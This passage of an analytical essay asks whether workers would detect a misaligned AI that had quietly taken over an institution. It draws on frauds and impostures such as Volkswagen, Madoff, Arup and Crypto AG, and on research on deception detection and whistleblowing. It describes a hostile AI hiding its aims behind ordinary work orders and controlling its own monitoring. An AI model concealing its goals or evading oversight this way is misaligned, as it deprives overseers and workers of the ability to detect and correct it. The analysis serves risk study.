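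Volkswagen employed about 600,000 people, and only a small minority, including the engineers who designed the software, needed to know that it cheated on emissions tests. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, some engineers objected during development, and a supervisor told them to go ahead and not get caught. It is less clear how far up the company this knowledge went. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive at the time, has denied wrongdoing. A German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud in 2025.

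Workers on the assembly line had no comparable reason for suspicion. A control unit looks the same and is installed the same way whatever software is on it. Dealers sold the cars as clean diesels and could believe they were, because the cars had passed the tests. These workers are the nearest historical match for the data centre technician. Nobody had to give them a strange order or lie to them about their own task, because the deception was in a component they did not need to understand.

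Outsiders exposed the cheating by measuring the cars' emissions. Researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to test diesel cars as they drove, for a study whose sponsors hoped to show how clean American diesels were, and published the results in 2014. Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations for more than a year, until an employee disobeyed his superiors in August 2015 and told California officials that the cars behaved differently during tests. The US government made the case public the following month.

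The secret lasted about nine years, but it depended on people who understood it, and one of them revealed it. A misaligned AI that wrote the software itself would not need engineers who knew the secret. Outsiders could still test its products, though, unless it kept them inside its own data centres.

### Madoff's two businesses

Bernard Madoff's firm in New York had a respected share-trading business with its own traders, computers and customers. On another floor, a much smaller staff ran an investment service for wealthy people and charities. That service was a Ponzi scheme, in which the operator pays old investors with new investors' money. Its staff sent out statements describing trades that had never happened. When the scheme collapsed in December 2008, the accounts showed about $65 billion, most of which had never existed.

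A trader upstairs could work honestly at the firm for years and know nothing of this. Her work would still help the fraud, because a busy trading floor made the whole firm look sound. Prosecutors found that Madoff had also moved hundreds of millions of dollars of investors' money into the trading business, so money from the fraud helped pay the wages of people who did not know it existed.

It is harder to say what the staff of Madoff's investment service knew. Five former employees told a jury that he had deceived them too, and that they had trusted him and done as he asked, but the jury convicted all five in 2014. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, two of them, both programmers, told Madoff in 2006 that they would not produce any more false records, then accepted more money and stayed quiet. Workers may start out ignorant, come to suspect something and end up as accomplices,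 and even a trial may not establish when each change happened. An AI that controlled a payroll could pay people to keep quiet in the same way, but it would first have to find out that they had doubts.

Madoff said he began the fraud in the early 1990s, while prosecutors traced it to the 1970s. Either way, it continued through several inspections by regulators. It ended because the financial crisis led investors to ask for about $7 billion he did not have. He confessed to his two sons, who worked in the trading business and said they had known nothing. They reported him to the authorities through a lawyer.

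A Ponzi scheme has to fail eventually because it pays out more than it earns. An AI that used a captured institution to build real factories and sell their products would not have to fail for that reason. The trading floor is therefore a better model for the AI argument than the fraud on the other floor, because it shows how a working business can shelter something its own staff would reject.

### The loss at Arup

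In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, paid about $25 million to thieves. The employee had received a message about a confidential transaction that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, and at first suspected fraud. The employee stopped doubting the request after a video call with people who seemed to be the finance chief and several other colleagues, and then made 15 transfers. The thieves had used AI to fake everyone else on the call.

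The fraud came to light about a week later, when the employee contacted head office. By then the money was gone. Arup had about 18,000 staff, and the thieves controlled only this one, for a few days and for one kind of task.

Seeing a colleague's face and hearing her voice used to be a reasonable way to check a suspicious message. At Arup the thieves faked both, which made the employee more confident in the order. A worker who began to doubt her regional manager and asked for a video call could be falsely reassured in the same way. Contacting head office separately did work at Arup, because the thieves had imitated the company's management but did not control it.

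### A research centre with a manager who did not exist

The most recent case is also the closest to a pure example of a captured institution. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) described a Russian influence campaign, which the company called Dark Clark, that used a front organisation in Latin America. The organisation, the Social Research Center, presented itself as a platform for research on Indian communities in Latin America and the region's relations with India, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

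*OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes how the centre's Russian operators hired real employees, paid their salaries and directed their work under the invented name Mia Clark. The employees interviewed experts and wrote reports. OpenAI counted more than 60 articles from the centre, many of which contained original research. OpenAI judged that the employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation" and did their research in good faith.

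OpenAI said only that the available evidence suggests this. Part of that evidence is reports that the operators wrote to their superiors with ChatGPT. Some of those reports exaggerated successes or took credit for events that the operators had nothing to do with. Operators who wanted to impress their superiors also had a motive to exaggerate how thoroughly they had fooled their researchers. But the articles exist, so it is hard to dismiss the centre as something the operators made up.

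NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the same operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and got some schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed one such event. In response to a Polish news report about it, a member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera. Teachers who thought they were following their own education authority's instructions had supplied material for a quarrel between Poland and Ukraine.

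None of this depended on advanced AI. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their bosses, and OpenAI thought the campaign closely resembled complex operations from before AI. NPR notes a similar Russian operation in 2020, which posed as an independent news outlet called Peace Data. The outlet also hired freelance journalists who did not know who was behind it.

As far as the published accounts show, no researcher at the centre exposed the operation. OpenAI discovered it from the operators' own conversations with ChatGPT and banned their accounts, so the researchers' obedience and ignorance had not protected the operators. People who monitor a misaligned AI's computations and messages might likewise learn its aims without help from its workers. In Shulman's scenario, however, the AI has already gained control of that monitoring.

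### What the cases have in common

The table sets the six cases side by side.

| Case | Who appeared to be in charge | What the staff knew | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köpenick, 1906 | An army captain acting for the kaiser | Soldiers and local police believed the orders were genuine | An afternoon | Voigt left, and the prisoners reached a real general |
| Hoax police calls, 1994–2004 | A police officer | Managers saw the harm but believed the caller | Up to a few hours per call, about ten years in all | In Mount Washington, a worker's refusal and a call to the real boss; the calls stopped after an arrest |
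| Volkswagen, 2006–2015 | The real management | Some engineers and managers knew; assembly workers and dealers had no reason to | About nine years | Road tests by outsiders, then an employee's admission |
| Madoff's firm, to 2008 | The real owner | Some staff knew; the trading business gave others honest work | At least 15 years, perhaps over 30 | Investors withdrew money, and Madoff confessed |
| Arup, 2024 | The chief financial officer and colleagues | One employee had doubts, which a faked call removed | About a week | The employee contacted head office |
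| Latin American research centre, exposed in 2026 | An invented manager | Staff apparently thought the centre was genuine | Unknown | OpenAI found the operation and banned its accounts |

In every case the orders came from an office that the staff already had reason to obey, so the deceivers did not have to win anyone's loyalty. Lee's objection that an AI would need devoted co-conspirators holds for the engineers at Volkswagen and the inner circle at Madoff's firm, who had to know what they were doing, but not for the soldiers, the traders or the researchers. A few informed people, or in some cases a single impostor, could use a larger number who did not know the aim.

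The tasks were usually brief or routine. A soldier stood at a door, an accountant made a transfer, and a researcher interviewed an expert. The strip-searches were the exception. They were neither routine nor easy to mistake for something harmless, and one worker's refusal ended the deception. This is consistent with the obedience experiments, in which the people who refused had some sign that the order was wrong.

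The deceived staff also had little contact with anyone who could have corrected them. At Köpenick, in Mount Washington and at Arup, the deception failed almost as soon as somebody reached the real superior. This is probably the most encouraging pattern for an optimist, because it suggests that people can expose an impostor without any expertise if they call the right person.

Checking an order with management exposes a deception only if the deceiver neither controls nor has misled the person who answers. Voigt, the hoax caller and the Arup thieves had taken over one link in a chain of command, while the real management remained in place above them. In the pessimist's scenario, the technician calls head office and an executive confirms the order, but that executive might be an AI or a sincere human whom an AI had misled. The call would then strengthen the technician's trust in a false order,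 as the video call did at Arup. Volkswagen's and Madoff's staff could not have learned the truth by checking whether an order really came from management, because it did, and those two secrets lasted far longer than an afternoon or a week.

### Scale, duration and stakes

Most of the deceptions involved far fewer people than a misaligned AI would need. Voigt deceived ten soldiers, and the Arup thieves deceived one employee. Madoff's whole firm had around 200 people. Cotra estimates that tens of millions of workers keep today's AI running.

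Volkswagen's 600,000 employees are weaker evidence that an AI could direct staff towards hidden aims than their number suggests. Nearly everything they did served the company's open purpose of making and selling cars, and they would have done much the same work if the engines had been clean. The hidden part was small and confined to one component. An AI could use a workforce in this way if its hidden aims overlapped almost completely with its company's stated ones. Volkswagen would be a poor precedent if the AI needed staff to build something that the stated purpose didn't call for.

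Volkswagen's secret lasted about nine years and Madoff's at least 15, so a hidden aim can survive inside a working company for roughly as long as Cotra's forecast would require. Lee's forecast would require several decades, and only the longest estimate of Madoff's fraud is close to that. Madoff had to deceive the same few hundred employees and a few thousand clients, whereas an AI would have to keep its secret in many companies and countries at once, including those where regulators and rivals were looking for signs of misaligned AI.

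The stakes differ even more, because investigators in these cases were looking into theft, pollution and propaganda. If a credible report suggested that an AI was using a company to prepare a takeover, governments would have reason to do far more than the regulators who missed Madoff. Workers would also have more reason to speak up, because they and their families would be in danger. But a report of a hostile AI in management might sound like a delusion, whereas everybody knows that fraud is common.

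None of these cases shows what workers do when they learn that their institution serves an enemy. Volkswagen's workers kept building cars after the scandal, but by then the company had admitted the cheating and its owners wanted it to obey the law. Arup's employees went on working for Arup itself, and the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 were serving their own government.

Human deceivers also needed other people to do the work that required knowing the secret, such as designing the software or inventing the trades. An AI might not, because copies of it could do that work among themselves. There would then be no disaffected engineer like the one who helped expose Volkswagen. But the secret would exist in computer systems that somebody might inspect, as OpenAI inspected the accounts of the Russian operators.

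### The cases nobody knows about

All six deceptions came to light, but this is no evidence that deceptions generally do, because one that stayed secret could not be on the list. Statistics on how companies discover fraud have the same selection effect, since they omit fraud that was never discovered.

Failed attempts are missing from the record too. A manager who hung up on the false policeman may never have mentioned it to anyone, and an accountant who deletes a suspicious message doesn't make the news. The known cases therefore overstate both how obedient staff are and how hard secrets are to keep.

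Known cases can mislead us about how often staff obey impostors and how often the deception is exposed. Suppose that impostors try to direct the staff of 1,000 organisations. In 900 of them, the staff refuse at once and nobody records the attempt. In the other 100, the staff obey, and 80 of those deceptions are later exposed. A historian would find only those 80 cases and might conclude that staff always obey and that the truth always comes out. In fact, staff obeyed in 10% of the organisations, and 80% of the successful deceptions were exposed.

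The same distortion biases the list toward short deceptions. A deception that began in 2015 and will run until 2050 can't yet appear in any history. Madoff's fraud is on the list partly because a financial crisis exposed it in 2008. If the crisis had come ten years later, he might still have been a respected financier in 2018.

Some of the cases were also short because the thieves needed little time. Voigt wanted the cash box and the Arup thieves wanted the transfers, so they had no reason to keep the deception going once they had the money. Their deceptions lasted an afternoon and a week, but we can't tell from that how long the soldiers or the accountant would have gone on obeying. We also can't tell whether an AI that needed a workforce for years could keep up appearances that long.

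Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, shows that an institution can serve hidden aims for decades. The CIA and the West German intelligence service secretly bought it in 1970. They had many of its machines built with weaknesses that let them read customers' messages. Most of the staff did not know who owned the company, although some of its engineers grew suspicious of the designs. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. Journalists published the full story in 2020, after obtaining the agencies' secret histories of the operation.

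## What would make workers suspect that their orders serve hidden aims?

The engineers at Crypto AG who distrusted the cipher designs had noticed a problem, but they could not tell from it who owned the company or who was reading its customers' messages. A technician in an institution that a misaligned AI had captured could understand just as little after her first discovery. She could find out three different things, each requiring different evidence.

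A worker could find out that an AI gives her orders if her manager's voice sounds artificial, if she never sees her manager's face, or if the company notifies her. This evidence about her manager would not show what the AI wants.

A worker could find out that something is wrong at her company from the orders and their results, such as an invoice for equipment that never arrived or an altered safety reading. Embezzlers, incompetent managers and foreign spies leave similar evidence.

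A technician could also find out that whoever is behind her orders is hostile to people in general, but she would first have to rule out human culprits. Orders from a thief or a spy would benefit some person or government. An order that hurt the owners, managers and customers alike would be harder to attribute to a human, but a technician seldom sees enough of a company to know that nobody gained. The AI's own messages and computations would be better evidence, but she normally can't read them.

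Workers may learn that an AI manages them and that its orders are odd without suspecting that it is hostile. The baristas in Stockholm knew the first two things but had no reason to think the AI hostile. The optimists' case depends on workers discovering the hostility, which is the hardest of the three to learn from inside a workplace.

### Six signs and their innocent explanations

Workers might become suspicious when an order doesn't fit their organisation's purpose, such as when a school caretaker is told to clear a classroom for server racks. The most likely explanation is a mistake, as when the café's AI manager bought eggs that nobody could cook. Management may also have a plan it hasn't announced, since companies often keep a new line of business confidential until it is ready. Waiting helps workers distinguish these cases from something worse, because managers usually correct mistakes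 and announce plans eventually.

Workers might become suspicious if their company keeps spending with no customer in view. For example, an accounts clerk might pay for a third warehouse of transformers and be unable to find anyone who ordered them. But firms often build ahead of demand and misjudge it, and AI managers can do the same. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes one such mistake by Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market. An honest firm that overbuys will eventually cancel orders, sell at a loss or run short of cash. Years of spending with no buyer and no complaint from the owners would be harder to explain, though investors have kept some loss-making companies going for a long time.

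A manager whom nobody has met in person would once have seemed strange in most workplaces, but is now normal at companies with no offices. The American Association for Physician Leadership describes Zapier, a software company with staff around the world, as fully remote. An employee of such a firm may know her boss only from a screen.

Pressure to skip normal checks is common even where everybody sincerely wants the official goal, though it looks sinister. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* retells the best-known example. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F because cold could affect the rubber seals. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. It was 36°F at liftoff, and all seven crew members died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan went to the archives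 expecting to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. She found that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and had consistently followed it.

Departments may explain the same work differently. The purchasing office might say a cable is for a hospital, while the site office says it is for a data centre. Often they haven't spoken to each other. AHRQ (2005), an American health agency that summarised Vaughan's book for hospitals, lists knowledge scattered among separate groups among the causes of the disaster it describes. An AI might contradict itself less than human managers do. Fortune reports that each of Andon Labs' businesses has a lead agent directing others that handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. If such agents shared all their information, their explanations would agree, true or not, so agreement between departments should not reassure a worker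 much.

Visible harm or illegality is the clearest sign that something is wrong, but it is poor evidence of who is responsible, because human managers also pollute rivers, falsify records and ignore safety rules to save money. Such signs may also appear late or never, since in the pessimist's argument the AI gives orders that look harmless.

### How much one odd order should count for

Workers can use Bayes' rule to weigh a possible sign of hidden aims against its innocent explanation. They multiply the odds they had given beforehand that their orders serve hidden aims by how many times more likely the sign would be if that were true than if it were false.

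Suppose the chance that a hostile AI directs a given company is 1 in 100,000, and that an odd order is 50 times as likely at a company it directs as at any other. Nobody has measured either number, and they only illustrate how the evidence adds up.

| Independent odd orders | Odds of hostile direction | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99,999 | 0.001% |
| One | 50 to 99,999 | 0.05% |
| Two | 2,500 to 99,999 | 2.4% |
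| Three | 125,000 to 99,999 | 56% |

A worker who sees one odd order can reasonably ignore it, because the chance of hostile direction is still only about 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. Three such orders raise it to 56%. But if three workers each see one, each of them stays at 0.05% unless they compare notes, and large organisations make that difficult. Vaughan called the poor communication between the layers of NASA's administration "structural secrecy", according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume. Such secrecy can keep workers from combining what they have seen even if nobody intends it.

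Odd orders also aren't usually independent. A manager who has misread a plan may order the wrong pump, then the wrong pipes for it, and then a wall in the wrong place. After the first odd order, the next two are to be expected. If the second and third each only doubled the odds of a hidden aim, the chance of one after all three orders would be 0.2%, not 56%.

Ordinary crime weakens the inference even more. Suppose that one company in 100 is hiding a fraud, that a hostile AI runs one in 100,000, and that each odd order is 50 times more likely at either kind of company than at an honest one. After three odd orders, the chance that something is wrong is 99.9%, but the chance of a hostile AI is only about 0.1%, because the orders are equally likely under both explanations and fraud was a thousand times more likely to begin with. A worker who is nearly certain that her company is hiding something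 therefore has almost no reason to suspect a hostile AI unless she also finds evidence that a fraud would be unlikely to produce.

Pooling reports can also mislead people who count only the odd orders. Suppose 1% of workers at an honest company get an odd order in a given year, and 50% at a captured one. Among 300 employees, an honest company would produce about three odd orders and a captured one about 150, so finding only three suggests an honest company. The 56% applies if only three workers looked and all three saw something odd. A union or regulator that gathered reports would also have to ask how many workers had noticed nothing.

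### Why the question may never come up

The calculation assumes that the worker is asking whether somebody is deceiving her. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, thinks people hardly ever ask this. According to his truth-default theory, which he summarises for general readers in *Truth Default Theory*, people believe what others tell them, without considering that it might be false, until something triggers suspicion.

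Levine outlined the theory for other researchers in a 2014 article. Targow (2020) submitted that article to the Supreme Court of California with *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief*, to argue that jurors need context to recognise a lying witness. The article describes an experiment by David Clare in which people heard true and false statements, and some listed their thoughts before anyone had raised the subject of lying. Fewer than 5% mentioned honesty or deception.

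The article lists five things that can make a listener suspicious: the speaker has an obvious motive to lie, seems dishonest, contradicts himself, or says something that conflicts with what the listener knows, or a third person warns her. A work order for a cooling pump gives a technician none of these reasons for suspicion. She also can't see the sender's face or hear a tone of voice in a written order, but this makes little difference because, according to Levine, people who judge honesty by a speaker's manner do only slightly better than chance.

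Research on lie detection supports his view. In *Accuracy of deception judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined results for 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. Most people in such experiments know they are looking for lies. People without that prompt spot almost no lies as they happen, according to Levine's 2021 commentary, *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*.

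Levine once considered this trust lazy thinking but now considers it sensible. If one order in 1,000 is deceptive, a worker who trusts every order is right 99.9% of the time. A worker who judged orders only as accurately as Bond and DePaulo's subjects judged statements would be right about 61% of the time and would wrongly doubt 390 of every 1,000 honest orders, too many for any company to function.

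Levine and Street, in *Lie–truth judgments*, compare the theory that people believe by default with a rival theory, in which people weigh whatever information they have by how revealing it seems, and reach belief and disbelief through the same process. If the rival is right, better information would help workers even if nothing had already made them suspicious. But people may use information badly. In *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, a computer model that used the statistical cues properly detected lies better than the human participants, who relied too much on how they themselves behaved. Participants who lied more were also more suspicious. If the same holds at work, more honest employees would be slower to suspect a manager.

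Suspicion also fades. Levine describes a lower threshold, at which a person begins to wonder, and a higher one, at which she concludes that somebody has lied. If she finds no evidence after reaching the first, she goes back to believing what she is told. A technician who is puzzled by a strange order on Monday and has nobody to ask may have forgotten it by Friday.

Most lies that people uncover come to light well afterwards, through a confession or evidence that contradicts the lie. Active questioning also helps. In a study Levine cites, experts who could freely question possible cheaters were right more than 90% of the time. He thinks comparing a story with known facts is more useful than checking its internal consistency. A worker would therefore learn more by asking which customer is waiting for the transformers and contacting that customer than by asking her manager for a fuller explanation.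 The employee at Arup instead sought reassurance on a video call where the thieves controlled every answer.

People seem to extend the same trust to machines. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) begins with students who used references that an AI had made up.

### Getting used to it

Some workers notice an anomaly and then stop finding it strange, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. Before the Challenger accident, NASA knew the seals had a problem. Engineers examined the shuttle after each flight, worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it, at one stage by adding heat-resistant putty. According to Columbia Magazine, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept coming back. In 2003 a piece of foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and damaged a wing, and another seven people died. Foam had hit shuttles before, and NASA had come to treat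 that as normal too.

Workers who received one strange order a month could become less suspicious over time. Under Bayes' rule, the tenth order should add to the evidence of a hidden aim if it is independent of the others. But workers may treat the first nine as proof that strange orders are harmless, since nothing bad followed. That would be a mistake, because the harm from a hidden aim might come years after the work. It would be an easy mistake to make at a company whose AI manager had a long record of real blunders.

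Although the Challenger engineers had got used to some problems, they still saw a danger in the hours before the launch and objected. They didn't have enough data to convince the managers. Their objection gives some support to the optimistic view that specialists will notice when an instruction makes no sense.

A worker can also see everything that is happening and still not notice that it raises a moral question. *Ethical Fading* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 2004) describes how people deceive themselves until they no longer see the ethical side of a decision. Four things contribute: euphemisms, gradual change in small steps, mistakes about what causes what, and the limits of seeing the world from one's own position. An electrician who would have balked at an order to switch off the fire warnings may see an order to "retire redundant alarms" as housekeeping. *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading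 in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) applies the idea to people who behave unethically without intending to.

Max Bazerman and Ann Tenbrunsel describe a relevant experiment in an op-ed that the website Almendron reposted. Participants who faced a modest fine for breaking an agreement cheated more than those who faced none, because the fine led them to see the decision as financial rather than ethical. They add that when the ethical side of a decision fades from view, people overlook other people's wrongdoing as well as their own. If a company put a price on every breach of its rules, its staff might therefore consider only the cost of a breach and miss harm that an outsider would notice.

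Tenbrunsel and Messick doubted that ethics training would do much good unless it dealt with ethical fading, the self-deception by which people lose sight of the ethical side of a decision. But fading can explain a worker's silence only if the order has some visible ethical side. A technician told to replace a pump sees no ethical side to the order, so she isn't deceiving herself when she follows it.

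### Can people tell an AI from a person?

Researchers have studied one of the three discoveries directly by testing whether people can recognise AI text, voices and video. Many people can't recognise them in short exchanges with strangers.

In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a human from a machine by chatting with them. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular human character, and judges picked it as the human in 73% of games, more often than they picked the real people. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports on a test in Finnish, whose organisers had expected the language and culture to be difficult for the model. Over 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

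Workplace messages are no easier to identify as AI-written. In WICPA's *Workplace survey* (2026), 1,006 American workers saw two messages and had to say which one an AI had written. Of these workers, 48% chose the wrong one, and 74% of those who did were confident in their answer. The survey used a single pair of messages, so the result is weak evidence about the thousands of messages a manager sends.

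Knowing a person probably helps people recognize an AI imitating them, but it is unclear how much. Choudhury (2024) tested whether employees could distinguish their chief executive's answers from those of an AI trained on his earlier messages, and they identified the AI's answers correctly 59% of the time. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), strangers found AI replies about as plausible as a person's real ones, while acquaintances picked the real replies most often. Only five strangers and seven acquaintances took part. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages. Friends and colleagues who chatted with both the researcher and the system chose correctly in 13 of 20 rounds, which could easily be luck. In another ten rounds, the system competed against friends of the researcher who were also pretending to be the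 researcher, and seven of the judges preferred the system.

AI voices fool people in short recordings. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned 220 voices and played listeners pairs of clips without mentioning AI. Listeners took a clone and the original for the same person about 80% of the time. Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* reports a later study in which clones sounded as realistic as human recordings. AI systems did worse in live conversation. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports 2,968 judgments of spoken dialogues with nine AI systems, none of which passed as human. Voice systems have been improving quickly, so this may not hold for long.

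Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 silent video clips to 87 people, who were right 60% of the time. They did worst with clips an AI had made entirely from a written description, recognising 43% of them, and best with clips an AI had animated from a still picture. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports a similar test in which 20 reviewers judged videos of disasters and other emergencies.

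To show how much evidence a hunch provides, the last column below divides the rate at which people said "AI" about a fake by the rate at which they said it about the real thing.

| What people judged | Said "AI" of a fake | Said "AI" of the real thing | Factor for the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice clips (Barrington and colleagues) | 61% | 33% | 1.9 |
| Clips animated from a picture (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 79% | 36% | 2.2 |
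| Clips made from a description (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 43% | 36% | 1.2 |
| Videos of emergencies (*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*) | 60% | 23% | 2.6 |

A feeling that the manager's voice sounds artificial should therefore roughly double the odds that it is. If one manager in ten were an AI, that feeling would raise the chance to about 17%. The voice clips lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners were more accurate with longer ones. An employee who talks to her manager every week for a year hears far more of the voice, though she may never think to listen for signs that it is artificial.

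A worker could also ask whether she is dealing with an AI. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* reports that some of the people Luna interviewed for jobs had no idea it was an AI. When one applicant remarked that the interviewer's camera seemed to be off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face, but an AI with something to hide might answer differently.

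Even a worker who was certain that her manager was an AI would have little reason to conclude that it was hostile. If one in ten uncaptured companies used AI managers and every captured company did, learning that her manager was an AI would multiply the odds of hostile direction by ten, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10,000. If half of uncaptured companies used them, the odds would only double. Learning that the company had lied about it would be stronger evidence, but an uncaptured company might also lie, perhaps for fear of putting off customers or applicants.

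### When the work is exactly what an honest firm would order

Every sign so far depends on the AI's orders differing from an honest firm's. In the case Shulman describes, the factories are real and their products useful, so the orders need not differ at all. An order that an honest firm would give just as often has a factor of 1 in Bayes' rule, so seeing it doesn't change the chance that the orders serve a hidden aim. Even if ten million workers pooled everything they had seen, that chance would still be 1 in 100,000.

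A worker whose orders serve an AI's hidden aims misses them because nothing at her workplace reveals them, not because she is trusting or careless. Training her to be more suspicious would only make her doubt honest employers.

A hostile AI's orders would eventually have to differ from an honest firm's, and a shortage might make them differ sooner. If electricity ran short, an honest grid operator would normally supply hospitals before most server halls. Control-room staff told to do the opposite would know at once that the order was wrong, without needing any theory about AI. But only a few workers, such as grid controllers, planners and senior accountants, are in a position to see such choices. The crew that put up the power line would see no sign of them. And if the AI gave ordinary orders until it no longer needed workers, even the controllers would see the evidence too late for a strike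 to matter.

Evidence of the aim would then have to come from outside the workplace, or at least from people who examine the AI rather than its orders. Outsiders caught Volkswagen and the false research centre. Researchers could test how the AI behaves when it has a chance to seize power, or inspect its computations and its messages to copies of itself. In Shulman's scenario, where the AI controls its own monitoring, researchers would need equipment that it had not compromised.

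A warning from outside would also change how much an odd order should worry workers. Suppose that researchers published evidence that raised the chance of hostile direction at one company from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. A single odd order, multiplying the odds by the same factor of 50, would now raise the chance to about 34%, so a worker who had sensibly ignored such an order before the warning would now have good reason for alarm. For colleagues who had received only ordinary orders, the chance would stay at 1%, and they would have to decide what to do based on the researchers' evidence alone.

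Workers might not believe a warning, because a rival company or a foreign government could have faked it. People who know that fakes are common also reject real material, as the reviewers did when they called 23% of genuine emergency footage AI-generated. A warning that named particular sites and shipments would be easier to trust, because staff could compare it with delivery notes and meter readings that the researchers had never seen. The technician could also look up the three strange work orders she had dismissed over the past two years.

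## Would a worker who suspected something report it, and how long could the secret last?

Once the technician has looked up her three old work orders, she could ask her manager about them, call the company's hotline, write to a regulator, or say nothing. Nobody has studied workers who suspected that a hostile AI was directing them. But investigators and economists have studied how ordinary corporate fraud is discovered, and other researchers have studied why people keep quiet at work.

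### Who exposes fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly collects cases from its members. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed about 24% of the frauds. About a third of the tips came from outsiders such as customers and suppliers.

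The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone discovered it. A third were discovered within six months, and 5% lasted longer than five years. Frauds by people with more power lasted longer, with a median of eight months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers, and 23 for owners and executives.

ACFE's cases involve people who enrich themselves by misusing their employer's resources. The thief usually has honest managers above him who want to catch him. A captured institution is more like a company whose management is committing the fraud.

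Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, including Enron and WorldCom. They searched hundreds of news articles on each to find out who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, journalists 13%, regulators from outside the financial markets 13%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

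The true share for employees may be higher, because journalists may not mention tips they get from employees. The economists also credited only whoever started the chain of events. For Enron, they credited a regional edition of the Wall Street Journal, although the press had called Enron executive Sherron Watkins the whistleblower.

Both sets of figures leave out undiscovered frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many there are by using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, which then came under scrutiny from new auditors, nervous investors, and reporters looking for similar frauds. The paper compares how often frauds that began before the collapse were discovered at Andersen's former clients and at other companies.

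Suppose, to use invented figures, that fraud came to light at nine in every 100 of Andersen's former clients and three in every 100 other companies. Earlier research had found Andersen's clients no more dishonest than other auditors' clients, so at least nine in every 100 of the other companies must also have been committing fraud, and ordinary scrutiny had caught at most a third of them.

The economists' actual estimate of the share of frauds normally detected was also about a third, with a plausible range of 24% to 45%. It is an upper limit, because even the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds. The staff of Andersen's clients presumably knew about as much before the collapse as after it, but roughly three times as many frauds came to light once outsiders looked harder.

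### Why people who notice something keep quiet

Most people who see misconduct at work say they reported it. ECI (2025), an American organisation that studies workplace ethics, surveyed more than 2,800 US employees. Of those who had seen misconduct, 64% said they had reported it, down from 75% in 2017. A 2024 survey of 12,000 employees in 16 countries by the Institute of Business Ethics found the same rate, according to Dental Nursing's *Bullying and harassment go unreported in the workplace*.

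People overestimate how likely they are to report misconduct. In data from the compliance firm Ethisphere (2024), 93% of employees said they would report it if they saw it, but only 50% of those who had seen it did. Hofling's nurses similarly overestimated how likely they were to refuse a doctor's improper order.

These figures probably overstate how many workers would report a suspicion of hidden aims, because the surveys cover things like bullying, which a witness can recognise as wrong. The technician isn't sure her three work orders are anything to complain about.

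A worker would also have reason to fear the consequences of reporting. According to IBE's *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (2024), the two main reasons employees gave for not reporting misconduct were fear for their jobs and doubt that the organisation would act, each mentioned by 34%. Of those who did report misconduct, 46% said they had suffered for it.

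Employees who expose major frauds seem to fare worse. In the cases Dyck and colleagues studied, 82% of the employees who gave their names said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result. Many said they would not do it again. Some may have blamed the report for something that would have happened anyway, but their colleagues would still have seen it.

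Seniority gives whistleblowers little protection from retaliation. In a survey of 5,464 board members, managers and staff in 53 countries and territories by the accounting firm EY, four in ten of the board members had suffered retaliation or seen someone else suffer it (Insurance Journal, 2024). Personnel Today's *Hotlines fail to quell concerns over whistleblowing at global businesses* reports that 54% of people who had used a whistleblowing channel at a large organisation had faced pressure not to use it.

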